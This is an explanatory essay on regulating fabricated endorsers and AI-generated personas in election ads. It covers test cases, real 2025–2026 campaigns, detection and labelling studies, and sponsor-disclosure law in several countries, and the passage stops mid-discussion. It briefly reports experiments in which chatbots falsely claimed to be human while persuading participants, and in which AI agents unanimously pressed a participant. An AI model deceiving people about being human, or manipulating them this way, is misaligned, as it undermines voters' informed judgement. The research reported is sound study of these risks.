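# Regulating fabricated endorsers and synthetic personas in election campaigns

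## What fabricated endorsers are and how campaigns have used them

An endorsement is a public statement of support for a candidate or for one side of a ballot measure. Campaigns collect endorsements from politicians, unions and newspapers, and also from ordinary voters whose experience gives their opinion weight, such as a nurse talking about hospital waiting times or a shopkeeper talking about business taxes. A fabricated endorser is a person who does not exist, shown or quoted in campaign material as supporting or opposing a candidate or ballot measure. A campaign can invent one simply by printing a made-up quotation in a leaflet, but generative AI has made it much easier to give invented people a face and a voice. Video models can now turn a written description into footage of a person talking to the camera.

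Several kinds of law might apply to fabricated endorsers. Some election rules require sponsors to put their names on ads, and others forbid false claims of support. Consumer law covers fake testimonials, and newer statutes cover AI-generated campaign media. Which of these laws applies to an ad depends on fairly small differences in who appears, who wrote the words and who paid.

### Invented people and their neighbours

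A synthetic persona is an invented identity with a name, face or life story made wholly or partly with AI. Synthetic personas overlap with fabricated endorsers. A copywriter who makes up "Mary, 43, nurse" for a leaflet without using AI has created a fabricated endorser but not a synthetic persona. An AI-generated gardener who posts about tomatoes for six months is a synthetic persona, but becomes a fabricated endorser only when the account recommends a candidate. A persona account is a social media account in the name of a synthetic persona, and one operator may run a single account or a large network of them.

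A deepfake is AI-generated or altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The 2026 midterm elections in the United States produced many. In the Texas Senate race, the campaign of the Republican, Ken Paxton, released an AI video of the Democrat, James Talarico. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, wrote that the video showed Talarico taking a crayon to a Bible and giving a speech about religion and gender, and called the speech "fabricated". But Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote that Talarico had made the remarks in the past and that the campaign put them into a scene that never happened. In both accounts the video showed a real candidate who could respond, and Talarico did, saying that Paxton's side was "lying about a candidate in this race". When the endorser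 is an invented nurse, no real person's face or voice has been misused, so any complaint has to come from voters or the other side.

An endorser played by a hired actor is fabricated if a scriptwriter invented the character, even though the actor is a real person. The endorser is real if the actor is standing in for an actual supporter whose words the campaign has permission to use. An invented character is still a fabricated endorser when the ad carries a caption reading "actor", though the caption lets viewers know they are watching a performance.

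Real supporters who stay anonymous are not fabricated endorsers. A nurse who backs a candidate under a pseudonym, perhaps because her hospital dislikes political talk, really has the job, the opinion and the vote. Her account may look exactly like a persona account, and a reader scrolling past can't tell whether the person it describes exists.

A bot is an account that software operates. The term "persona" refers instead to whose life an account describes. Someone can run a persona account entirely by hand, and a bot can post polling averages under a polling firm's name without pretending to be anybody.

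### Five test cases

Five imaginary examples, all about a candidate called Lee, make it possible to try different laws on the same facts.

- The nurse ad is a paid ad for Lee. An AI-generated woman says in it that she is a local nurse and is voting for Lee. No such nurse exists. The ad correctly names its sponsor in an authorisation statement, which is the line on campaign material naming who paid for or approved it (a "disclaimer" in the United States, an "imprint" in the United Kingdom, a "promoter statement" in New Zealand).
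- The criminals ad comes from Lee's rival, who pays for it. AI-generated criminals, none of them real, praise Lee. Lee does not appear.
- The avatar account is an unpaid social media account in the name of an invented voter, who posts in Lee's favour. An unknown operator has run it for months.
- The actor ad has the nurse's script, word for word, spoken by a hired actor. It has no caption and involves no AI.
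- The re-voiced ad shows an AI-generated person speaking words that a real supporter of Lee wrote. The supporter has consented.

The nurse ad and the actor ad give voters the same false information, that a certain local nurse is voting for Lee. They differ only in how the sponsor produced the pictures. So a rule that reaches the nurse ad and misses the actor ad is really a rule about technology, and its defenders owe some account of why the technology matters. (Scale and cost are the obvious candidates.)

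The re-voiced ad uses the same technology as the nurse ad, but a real person holds the opinion. The figure on screen still meets the definition of a fabricated endorser, because the person shown does not exist. The definition fits this case least well, and a lot seems to depend on what the invented face adds. If the supporter who wrote the words is a retired accountant and the figure speaking them wears hospital scrubs, viewers get a genuine opinion with a false authority attached to it. This is better than the nurse ad because the opinion is real, but no better in how it misleads viewers about the speaker's authority.

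In the criminals ad, a rival exaggerates Lee's support in order to hurt Lee. The drafters of a law against falsely claiming someone's support probably had in mind candidates who exaggerate their own. The avatar account poses a different problem. It has no payment, no named sponsor and no single moment of publication, so a rule based on campaign spending would be hard to apply to it.

### Two campaigns that used invented people

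Esther Kim Varet, a Democrat running for Congress in California's 40th district, released her first campaign ad in late May 2025, mocking the Republican incumbent, Young Kim. According to Mediaite's *Democrat's AI Campaign Ad Mocks GOP Rival*, the ad's avatars appeared to be made with Veo 3, a Google model launched around the same time that generates video with speech and sound. "I'm a fake person made by AI prompts," one began, before comparing itself to Kim. Another called Kim "almost as fake as I am". The joke was that Kim also takes prompts, from President Trump, on how to vote. Varet posted the video on X and asked for donations to air it on Fox News and other networks.

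These avatars are not real people and they speak against a candidate, so they fit the definition of a fabricated endorser. But it is hard to see whom they could mislead, because the whole point of the script is their confession. A law that banned all AI-generated people from political advertising would remove Varet's ad along with the nurse ad.

The second campaign was Andrew Cuomo's 2025 run for mayor of New York City. Cuomo, a former governor of New York, ran as an independent against Zohran Mamdani, who had beaten him in the Democratic primary. On 22 October, about 20 minutes into a debate, Cuomo's campaign posted a two-minute AI-generated video called "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani" and quickly deleted it, according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash*. TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With ‘Racist’ Imagery* describes the video most fully. It opened with Mamdani walking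 the streets with a set of keys and eating rice with his hands. Invented supporters, including pimps, drug dealers and drunk drivers, then each explained why they preferred Mamdani. One was a Black man shoplifting in a keffiyeh. At the end, Mamdani let a crowd of criminals out of a cell and the city burned.

Cuomo's spokesperson, Rich Azzopardi, called the video "a draft proposal that was neither finished nor approved." He said that a junior staff member had posted it by mistake, without the usual legal review, and that the campaign took it down five minutes later. But Prem Thakker, a reporter for the news outlet Zeteo, uploaded a copy, and other people kept sharing it.

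The criminals ad was clearly modeled on Cuomo's video, but Cuomo's video combined invented people with a deepfake of a real candidate, showing Mamdani in scenes that never took place. That difference matters because some laws have a real-person requirement, meaning they apply only to media that depicts a real individual or a candidate. Such a law might cover Cuomo's video because it depicts Mamdani, but it would not cover the criminals ad, in which Lee never appears.

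The critics TheWrap quoted objected to the video's racist stereotypes rather than to false endorsement, and probably few viewers took the pimp for an actual Mamdani voter. Varet and Cuomo both made it obvious, in different ways, that their ads were artificial. The nurse ad, by contrast, works only if viewers don't notice the fabrication.

### What the 2026 counts include

No one knows how often campaigns run ads like the nurse ad. The best figures on AI in American political advertising come from the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks campaign ads, and they cover all ads that sponsors generated or enhanced with AI. In its first count, published on 28 May 2026, the Project reported 33 such ads, with at least $19.7 million spent on them. Twenty of the 33 had first run since the beginning of April. By 4 September the total was 164 ads and just under $80 million,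 according to the Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). An October update, covering ads through 11 October, raised it to 220 ads and more than $137 million. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that these ads had run in 34 states. For the whole 2024 cycle, the Project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads.

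| Count published | Ads | Estimated spending | Ads with an AI label | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| 15 October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 81% |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, takes its total from the journalism institute Poynter. The short item doesn't say who did the counting, though its comparison with 2024 (more than 3,000 times as much) fits the Project's baseline. These sums are large but a small part of all campaign advertising. In October the ad-tracking firm AdImpact put the total for the cycle at more than $10 billion, as Dale Leal reported, which makes the $137 million a little over one percent.

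An AI label is a notice on the material that AI was used to make or alter it. The Project calls this a disclaimer, which can be confusing because Americans use the same word for the authorisation statement. An ad can have one without the other, and the nurse ad, which names its sponsor correctly, may well have no AI label. In the September count, 69 percent of the ads had no AI label, and they accounted for 78 percent of the spending, so they cost more on average than the labelled ads.

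The labelled share fell from 48 to 27 percent in under five months. Campaigns may have become less open, but some of the fall, possibly most of it, could be due to better searching. The Project's method changed over the same months. Ads got onto the May list mostly because they carried an AI label or because journalists or AdImpact had reported the use of AI, and the Project's own coders had only just started work. By September, staff were also flagging ads that looked AI-made and confirming them as a team, which is the main way for an unlabelled, unreported ad to get onto the list.

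None of the published figures separates invented people from deepfakes. The May and September releases give one total for everything that sponsors generated or enhanced with AI, and neither Greenwood nor Rogelberg reports a breakdown for October. Rogelberg describes uses ranging from replacements for stock footage, such as a handshake, to the likeness of a candidate, so the total can include invented people who don't endorse anyone, like those in an AI-generated handshake.

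The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (June 2026) reports that AI appears almost exclusively in attack ads, often showing an opponent doing or saying something embarrassing. Its leading example is a six-figure campaign by the group Citizens for Sanity that used a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress. If this rough impression from press coverage is right, supportive fakes like the nurse ad were rare, at least in the first half of the year.

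There is good reason to distrust it, though. Michael Franz, one of the Project's directors, said in May that the team could catch obvious deepfakes, such as an ad in the Maine governor's race with Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but that "we miss less obvious uses of AI". A coder can ask whether the Obama scene ever happened, but has nothing to check an unknown woman in scrubs against. Unless the sponsor adds an AI label or a journalist takes an interest, she passes for a local nurse or an actor. The Project says that all its totals are undercounts. The shortfall is probably larger for plausible invented people than for deepfakes of politicians, but the totals don't show how much larger.

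The Project would miss the avatar account for the simpler reason that it tracks only ads. It covers broadcast television, connected television and digital platforms, and uses AdImpact's estimates of what each ad cost. An account for an invented voter that posts for months without buying an ad would not appear in the data.

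## What is false when the endorser does not exist, and whether voters are misled

A voter watching the nurse ad can no more check the woman in scrubs than the Wesleyan coders can. The case for regulating the ad starts from the claim that its sponsor deceives this voter. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. By running a testimonial, a campaign tells voters that someone with this experience exists and holds this view.
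2. Voters give that some weight, on top of whatever they make of the policy claim itself.
3. If the endorser is fabricated, no such person exists, and what the campaign told voters is false.
4. Voters can't catch this falsehood the way they might catch a doubtful policy claim, because there is no person to check it against.

### Objections to the argument

Voters may not take the nurse ad as testimony. Advertisers have long used actors, and few people who watch a couple at a kitchen table worrying about the gas bill think they are seeing a real conversation. If viewers see the nurse ad as a dramatization of what a nurse might think, the campaign hasn't told them that she exists. The strength of this objection depends mostly on the script. In the kitchen-table scene, the campaign makes no claim about anyone in particular, but the woman in the nurse ad talks to the camera in the first person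 and gives her job and her vote, as real endorsers do.

The long use of actors in ads doesn't show that the nurse ad is honest, either. Viewers usually can't tell how the sponsor made the pictures, so they assume the same things about the woman whether she is generated or played by an actor. Either both sponsors deceive viewers or neither does.

Evidence on political advertising in general suggests that voters give endorsers little weight. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that social, cultural and personal factors influence how people vote more than AI-generated content does. But Brennen had also said, in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might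 backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), that ads can affect turnout, fundraising and mobilisation. A fabricated endorsement is still a lie if it moves few votes, but a law against it is then harder to justify.

A testimonial from an invented nurse misrepresents who is speaking, but what it leads voters to believe may still be true. Waiting times at the local hospital may really have doubled, as she says. There may also be forty real nurses nearby who plan to vote for Lee and would have said the same thing on camera, in which case a viewer who concludes that local nurses like Lee is right. The best reason to object to the invention is probably that a real endorser can refuse. She publicly attaches her face to the opinion, and her colleagues can argue with her about it the next morning. A campaign that can't find a nurse willing to do this has learned something about its candidate,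 and by inventing one it keeps that from voters.

This answer is a fairly weak objection to the re-voiced ad, because the ad's writer could have refused and didn't. The argument that the ad deceives voters is very weak unless the face adds a false authority, as with the accountant in scrubs.

As for checking, a claim that Lee's plan would cut waiting times leaves voters with budget figures and the record of similar plans to look at. With an invented nurse there is nobody to interview and no employer to ring. One can object that whether a nurse exists is a far simpler question than whether a plan will work, and that a reporter can just ask the campaign to produce her. That is right, but only the sponsor can settle it, because a voter has no way to show that no nurse in the county matches the woman on the screen. The objection that seems harder to answer is that voters can't check a real nurse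 who supports Lee under a pseudonym either, and she deceives nobody about her job or her vote. So the difficulty of checking can't be what makes the nurse ad wrong. The wrong is that the sponsor knows the statement is false, and the difficulty of checking makes it a safer lie to tell. (Whether the state may punish that lie is a question for free speech law.)

### Can viewers tell?

The argument also depends on viewers not recognizing that the endorser is fabricated. The closest test so far comes from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which used 271 real five-second clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video models. Each clip shows one person speaking straight to the camera, in a studio interview or at an official event. Viewers correctly identified 52.6 percent of the synthetic clips and 76.0 percent of the real ones.

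Viewers did somewhat better than guessing, although the researchers call the first figure near chance. They called 53 percent of the synthetic clips fake and 24 percent of the real ones, whereas guessing would have produced equal rates. Still, they missed nearly half of the synthetic speakers. On two collections of deepfakes that the team used for comparison, viewers caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent. The best of nine automated detectors did only modestly well, scoring 69.7 on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect sorting.

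The clips had no sound, and the researchers excluded any with text on the screen. A real campaign ad would let viewers hear a voice and give them more time to judge, but it would also distract them with music, captions and quick cuts, so it isn't obvious whether they would be better or worse at spotting a fake.

Other recent tests used still faces, voices or scenes. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30. Each person saw 40 faces, half invented, for 2.75 seconds each, and heard 40 voices, half cloned from real speakers. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of natural, historical and film-like scenes. The AI clips that were hardest to detect were those Veo 3 made from a written description alone.

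| Test | What people judged | AI items spotted | Real items recognised | Invented people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Clips of one speaker | 53% | 76% | In part; some clips began from a frame of a real speaker |
| Ivory and colleagues | Still faces | 57% | 74% | Yes |
| Ivory and colleagues | Voices | 51% | 56% | No, clones of real speakers |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Scenes made from text | 43% | 64% | No speakers |

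*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the video studies, used everyday scenes rather than endorsers. Each of 973 Americans judged whether 18 silent clips were human-made or AI-generated. Half the clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants got 62.5 percent right. On average, they predicted their own scores almost exactly but overestimated their rank by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of individual judgements were also more willing to share the clips and more inclined to call them human-made.

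These scores probably overstate how well ordinary viewers detect fakes, because people in a detection test know that some of the items are fake. Ivory and colleagues make this point about their own results. In *Avatars versus the people*, participants distinguished computer-made avatars of real people from photographs about 87 percent of the time when asked to, but only 28 percent had noticed on their own that the set included avatars. A voter half-watching the nurse ad between two other ads is more like a participant who has not yet been asked to look for avatars.

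Some evidence suggests that people can often tell generated video from real video when they see both. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report on an avatar generator, found that annotators picked the real recording 77.8 percent of the time when they saw it next to a generated video of the same person. Voters can't make that comparison with the nurse ad because the nurse does not exist.

In older work on invented faces, people mostly did worse. *What you see is not what you get anymore* recounts an earlier experiment in which untrained people classified 48.2 percent of faces correctly, and 59 percent after training. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, used faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Ordinary participants spotted about 30 percent of the invented faces, and "super-recognisers", people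 with exceptional memory for faces, spotted 41 percent. After five minutes of training, people did better than chance.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found that faces from the newest were not always the hardest to detect. The gains from detection training also lasted at least five months. However, when researchers screened out every face with an obvious flaw, ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance but remained confident, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). A campaign would presumably do the same screening before paying for airtime.

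Research on voice cloning is relevant mostly to the re-voiced ad, where a campaign could clone the supporter's own voice for the figure on the screen. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time and correctly identified an AI voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time.

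None of these experiments directly tests the argument from deception, because the researchers asked people whether the media was AI-generated, not whether the person shown exists or holds the opinion. A hired actor playing a nurse would count as "real" in all of these tests. A viewer who fails to spot the AI in the nurse ad might still assume that the nurse is played by an actress, and so avoid the false belief that she is a real nurse. A viewer who always detects AI would identify the nurse ad as synthetic, but that skill would not help her recognize that the hired actor isn't a nurse.

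### Whether invented speakers persuade

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) provides the best available comparison of an actor's performance with an AI-altered version of it. The people in its deepfake videos were invented characters. In one experiment with 275 participants, a local official named John Carter seemed to admit on a hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. Some participants saw an actor play Carter, and others saw the same scene with another actor's face swapped in. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). Among those given no warning, the average was 2.18 for the actor and 2.14 for the face swap.

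With fewer than 40 people in each of these two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The researchers also acknowledge that the fictional set-up may have encouraged people to play along. But if the result also holds for endorsements, the nurse ad and the actor ad should be about equally persuasive, and the production method should affect only cost.

A second line of work tests whether chatbots persuade more when they pass for human. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots that claimed to be human with chatbots that said they were AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 scale points straight afterwards (standard error 0.033) and 0.018 points five weeks later (standard error 0.038). This counts somewhat against the premise that voters give weight to the speaker. However, a chatbot persuades with arguments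 and can reply to voters, while the nurse ad contains hardly any argument. If the nurse's job and vote carry no weight, it is hard to see how the ad could persuade anyone.

Two other results concern AI persuasion more broadly. AAPC's *October 17 2024 Advocacy News* (2024), a bulletin from the American Association of Political Consultants, reported a Higher Ground Labs finding that skilled teams using AI made ads just as persuasive as those of all-human teams. That comparison did not test invented endorsers as such. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is a field experiment whose title states its result. An experiment could settle the question for fabricated endorsers by having a real nurse, an actor and an AI-generated woman deliver the same script about the same vote, with a control group that hears the claim without an identified speaker. None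 of the studies discussed here did this.

There is even less evidence on how voters respond to the apparent number of endorsers. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) cites a 2007 paper by Weaver, Garcia, Schwarz and Miller on how people infer the popularity of an opinion from how familiar it feels, so that one repetitive voice "can sound like a chorus". If that applies to campaigns, an invented crowd gives a sponsor less than one might fear, because repeating one real endorser's ad would have part of the same effect. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which 127 participants each discussed policy preferences and factual claims in a group chat with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout, and the researchers treat such unanimity as a trigger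 for bias. But a chat with three opposing agents is very different from a social media feed full of apparent neighbours who support Lee.

### What AI labels change

If viewers can't tell that an endorser is fabricated, one remedy is to label the ad. Brennen's team at New York University tested labels before the 2024 election, with about a thousand participants according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each person saw two ads for made-up candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried Michigan's required label, which calls a video "manipulated by technical means" and doesn't mention AI. Others carried Florida's, which names generative AI, and the rest had no label.

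Labels lowered viewers' ratings of the candidate who had used AI. Brennen told Marketplace that the effects were "honestly pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Ratings fell for candidates from the viewer's own party or with no party, since viewers had already rated the other side's candidates low. In attack ads, the label lowered ratings of the attacker but did not help the person attacked. On that evidence, a label on the criminals ad would slightly lower ratings of Lee's rival but would not reduce the damage to Lee. Engadget adds that people said they would be more likely to report a labelled ad on social media.

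The American Association of Political Consultants' foundation later ran its own test, which Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes. The foundation made two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, one without AI and one with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI. Viewers recorded their reactions moment by moment. Approval fell sharply when the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" appeared, even on the version without AI. Large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the small type. The consultants make political ads and have an interest in showing that labels do harm, but their finding about small type agrees with Brennen's.

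Other experiments found no such penalty. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that an AI label on written policy messages made no detectable difference to persuasion (0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96). The sample was 1,500 Americans, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. TV Technology's *Study* reported that the research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of label on commercial video ads and saw no decline on any measure.

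One way to reconcile these results is that a label lowers people's opinion of the messenger but barely changes how persuasive they find the argument. An endorsement depends almost entirely on the messenger, so a label might weaken the nurse ad more than it would a policy essay. That is a guess, since the New York University and consultants' studies used fictional candidates and the text study showed no person.

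Stronger warnings do more, but viewers are still influenced by what they have seen. In their first experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky told some of their 175 participants in advance that the bribery video was a deepfake. Those participants still rated Carter's guilt at 0.87, against −0.40 for a control group who watched a version with slot-machine noise drowning out the confession, a large gap of 0.96 standard deviations. In the 275-person experiment, the warning cut the rating from 2.14 to 0.62, still above the control group's −0.29 (a gap of 0.60 standard deviations). In a third experiment, with 223 people and an AI-generated vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, the rating was 1.04 after a warning, against 2.00 for a real video without one. People who learn that the nurse is AI-generated may likewise still come away thinking that nurses back Lee.

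A fake may affect viewers' feelings for longer than it affects their beliefs. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, made this point about fakes of real public figures in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026). *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) offers some laboratory support. An AI label on a face changed how viewers evaluated it but not the brain signal that the researchers used to measure emotional response.

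A more basic problem with the label's wording is that "AI-generated" is true of both the nurse ad and the re-voiced ad, and doesn't tell viewers whether anyone holds the opinion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) points to a better kind of notice. It compared the European Commission's "AI generated" badge with a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion, and found that disclosing that intent reduced persuasion. The equivalent for the nurse ad would be a line such as "this nurse is not a real person", which would correct the actual falsehood and work just as well on the actor ad. None of these experiments tested such a line.

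Labels and warnings can also affect material that has neither. When Clark and Lewandowsky gave people only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, ratings of guilt after the real video fell from 2.18 to 1.49. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries less about people believing fakes than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. Viewers can infer little from the absence of a label. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), detection tools flagged 7.6 percent of campaign text samples and 6.1 percent of images as AI, and almost none of this material disclosed it. If a real nurse agrees to appear for Lee, some viewers will doubt that she exists, as viewers in the test by Shykula and colleagues doubted about a quarter of the real speakers.

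## Authorisation statements, which name the sponsor and not the speaker

An AI label on the nurse ad would show viewers how the campaign produced the nurse, while the authorisation statement already on the ad identifies who is responsible for it. Election laws required these statements on leaflets and posters well before anyone could generate images of people with AI, and the requirement applies however the sponsor made the pictures.

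### What the statement asserts

The information in these statements varies by jurisdiction. A "Paid for by" line in New York names the committee that spent the money. A US federal disclaimer names the payer and states whether a candidate authorised the ad. An Australian authorisation names whoever approved the content or, if nobody approved it beforehand, whoever sent it out. A British imprint gives the name and address of the "promoter" (whoever caused the material to be published) and of anyone the promoter was acting for.

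The Australian statute is the most explicit about the purpose. Its rules are meant to let voters know who is communicating with them, make those people responsible for what they put out, let officials trace it, and keep out anyone without a legitimate connection to Australia (Australian Government, 2026). A viewer of the nurse ad would probably say that a nurse is communicating with them, but under the statute it is the person who approved the script. The statute gives the example of a call centre, where the authoriser is whoever approved the content of the calls, not the caller. That makes sense when a human caller reads out somebody else's words, but it also means that the speaker's identity makes no difference under the rule.

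Australian law does forbid authorising an ad in the name of an invented person. A sponsor breaches section 321D of the Commonwealth Electoral Act if the details in the authorisation statement are incorrect, and the Australian Electoral Commission's *Electoral communications escalation scenarios* (2021) lists an ad "authorised by fictitious person/entity" as a breach. Lee's campaign would therefore break the law if it authorised the ad under the nurse's made-up name, but it complies if it gives its own name, even though she is the one speaking in the ad.

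No one checks what the speaker says, either. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Authorising electoral communications* (2026) lists truth among the things the Act does not regulate, except for material that misleads people about how to cast a vote. Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, told a Senate inquiry in May 2024 that misinformation is lawful if its sponsor has authorised it, according to *AEC powerless to stop deepfake calls* (2024), a news summary on the MP Kate Chaney's website.

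### Who must include one, and on what

In American federal elections, the duty to include a disclaimer generally depends on spending. *52 U.S.C. § 30120 Publication and Distribution of Statements and Solicitations* (2023) applies when a political committee "makes a disbursement" for public political advertising, or when any person does so for ads that expressly advocate electing or defeating a candidate. Online, according to *Advertising and disclaimers* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the rule, it covers messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on someone else's site or platform. Committees must also put disclaimers on their own websites and mass emails, but a free post on a social network seems to fall outside the rule even when a committee writes it. A private citizen needs a disclaimer to run a paid video ad urging people to vote for Lee, but not to post the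 same video for free.

Television and radio ads are also subject to the "stand by your ad" rule. If Lee's campaign pays for the nurse ad, Lee must say on air that he or she approved it, and on television Lee's face must fill the screen or at least 80 percent of its height. This is the only rule discussed here that puts a real person in front of the viewer. It links the candidate to the nurse but doesn't show that she exists. Cuomo's spokesperson could blame a junior staff member for the criminals video, which was released online, where the rule does not apply. A candidate who had approved the ad on camera would find that excuse harder to use.

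The New York State Senate's *Political communication* sets out New York's rule, which applies to political committees that make an expenditure for a political communication. A committee that hires a studio to make the nurse video and then posts it for free has arguably made such an expenditure, so the rule may cover some unpaid posts that the federal rule doesn't. New York's rule matters here only if Lee is running for state or local office, because federal law displaces state disclaimer rules for ads that concern only federal candidates. Minnesota goes further and has alternative wording for campaign literature that cost nothing to make or distribute, though individuals and groups that don't have to register or report are exempt, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Disclaimer Requirement*.

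Australia's section 321D has three triggers, and any one of them is enough:

- Someone has paid for all or part of an electoral ad's distribution or production.
- The material is a leaflet, poster, sticker or similar printed item.
- A "disclosure entity", a class that includes parties, candidates, members of parliament and registered campaign groups, communicates the material or has somebody else do it.

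Communications for personal purposes are exempt unless they are paid ads. The Australian Electoral Commission applied these tests to Abbie Chatfield, a podcaster who interviewed the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the Greens leader, Adam Bandt, before the 2025 election. The commission's *AEC statement* (2025) accepted that the episodes could be seen as an attempt to influence votes. But it found no evidence that Chatfield had made money from the interviews or that either politician had creative control, so the episodes needed no authorisation.

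The United Kingdom extended its imprint requirement to digital material in November 2023, under the Elections Act 2022. The Electoral Commission's *Draft statutory guidance on digital imprints* (2023) distinguishes paid from unpaid material. Anyone who pays a platform to run a political ad, including a private individual, must add an imprint. Unpaid ("organic") material needs one only if it comes from or on behalf of a party, candidate, elected office-holder or registered campaigner, and relates to an election, a referendum or a petition to recall an MP.

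The British test for a "paid advert" counts only money or benefits given to the platform for running the ad, not the cost of making it. A party that pays an influencer to post on her own channel has therefore not bought a paid advert, but she still needs an imprint naming the party because she is publishing on its behalf. If an unregistered campaign group pays her instead, she seems to need no imprint. In Australia, the payment alone would be enough to require an authorisation statement.

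The Representation of the People Bill, now before Parliament, would narrow this gap. It would extend the duty on unpaid material to campaign groups that spend too little to register, according to the UK Government's *Imprints* (2026), which calls the present position a loophole. It would leave out individuals, to protect people giving their opinions online. Scotland already applies the wider rule to its own elections. Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* adds that imprints on material from political entities would have to give details of the affiliated party. Peers were still debating the bill at the end of November, Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*.

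| Rule | Unpaid posts | Small digital ads | Private individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Apparently not on social networks; committees' own websites and mass emails are in | Short version naming the payer, with the rest one action away | Yes, if they pay for ads expressly for or against a candidate |
| New York | Only if a committee spent money on the communication | Can leave the line off if they carry just a name, office and brief message, lack room, and link to it | No, the duty is on political committees |
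| Australia | Yes, if by or for a disclosure entity | A link to the statement is enough for text and image posts on social media | Yes for paid ads and printed matter, no for unpaid personal posts |
| United Kingdom | Yes, if by or for a party, candidate, office-holder or registered campaigner | A link is enough if the platform leaves no room | Only for paid ads |

### The five cases

The nurse ad complies with all four rules. The campaign paid for it and approved the script, and the authorisation statement gives the campaign's name and whatever contact details the law requires. In Australia a video must show the statement on screen and have it read aloud, so viewers would hear the invented nurse and then an accurate statement of who authorised the ad.

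The actor ad needs the same authorisation line in the same place, because the rules do not depend on who the speaker is.

The authorisation statement on the re-voiced ad does not name the supporter who wrote the words. If the campaign paid for and approved the ad, the statement names the campaign, and viewers can't tell from it that this testimonial, unlike the nurse's, has a real author. The criminals ad also complies once Lee's rival signs it, though on American television the rival would have to appear in person to approve it.

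If a private person runs the avatar account alone and pays nobody to promote the posts, none of the four rules seems to require a statement, and the British bill would not change that. Australia leaves some room for argument because its test counts payment for production. A subscription to a video generator could arguably count, though the post would also have to be an electoral advertisement.

If Lee's campaign secretly runs the account, British and Australian law require an authorisation statement on its election posts, because a candidate is communicating through them. Omitting the statement breaks the law, but enforcing the rule requires finding out who runs the account. In the United States, the federal disclaimer rule apparently doesn't require a statement even when a campaign runs the account, as long as nobody pays to place or promote the posts. In New York, it would depend on whether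 a committee had spent money on them.

The account could come back within the rules only if Lee's campaign openly reposted the invented voter's praise. Australia treats such a repost as a separate communication that will probably need the campaign's own authorisation, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Authorisations and content creators*. The British guidance gives a similar example, in which a campaigner who pays to boost a meme by a member of the public must add an imprint. The repost would name Lee's campaign correctly but still present the voter as real.

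### Whether the sponsor's name is enough

A defender of these rules can reply that voters don't need to know whether the nurse exists. They know that Lee's campaign made the ad and that campaigns choose whatever helps them, so they can discount what they see. This is a good reply for a lot of political advertising. For example, a viewer who learns that a hospital company paid for an ad against a health bill has a reason to doubt it.

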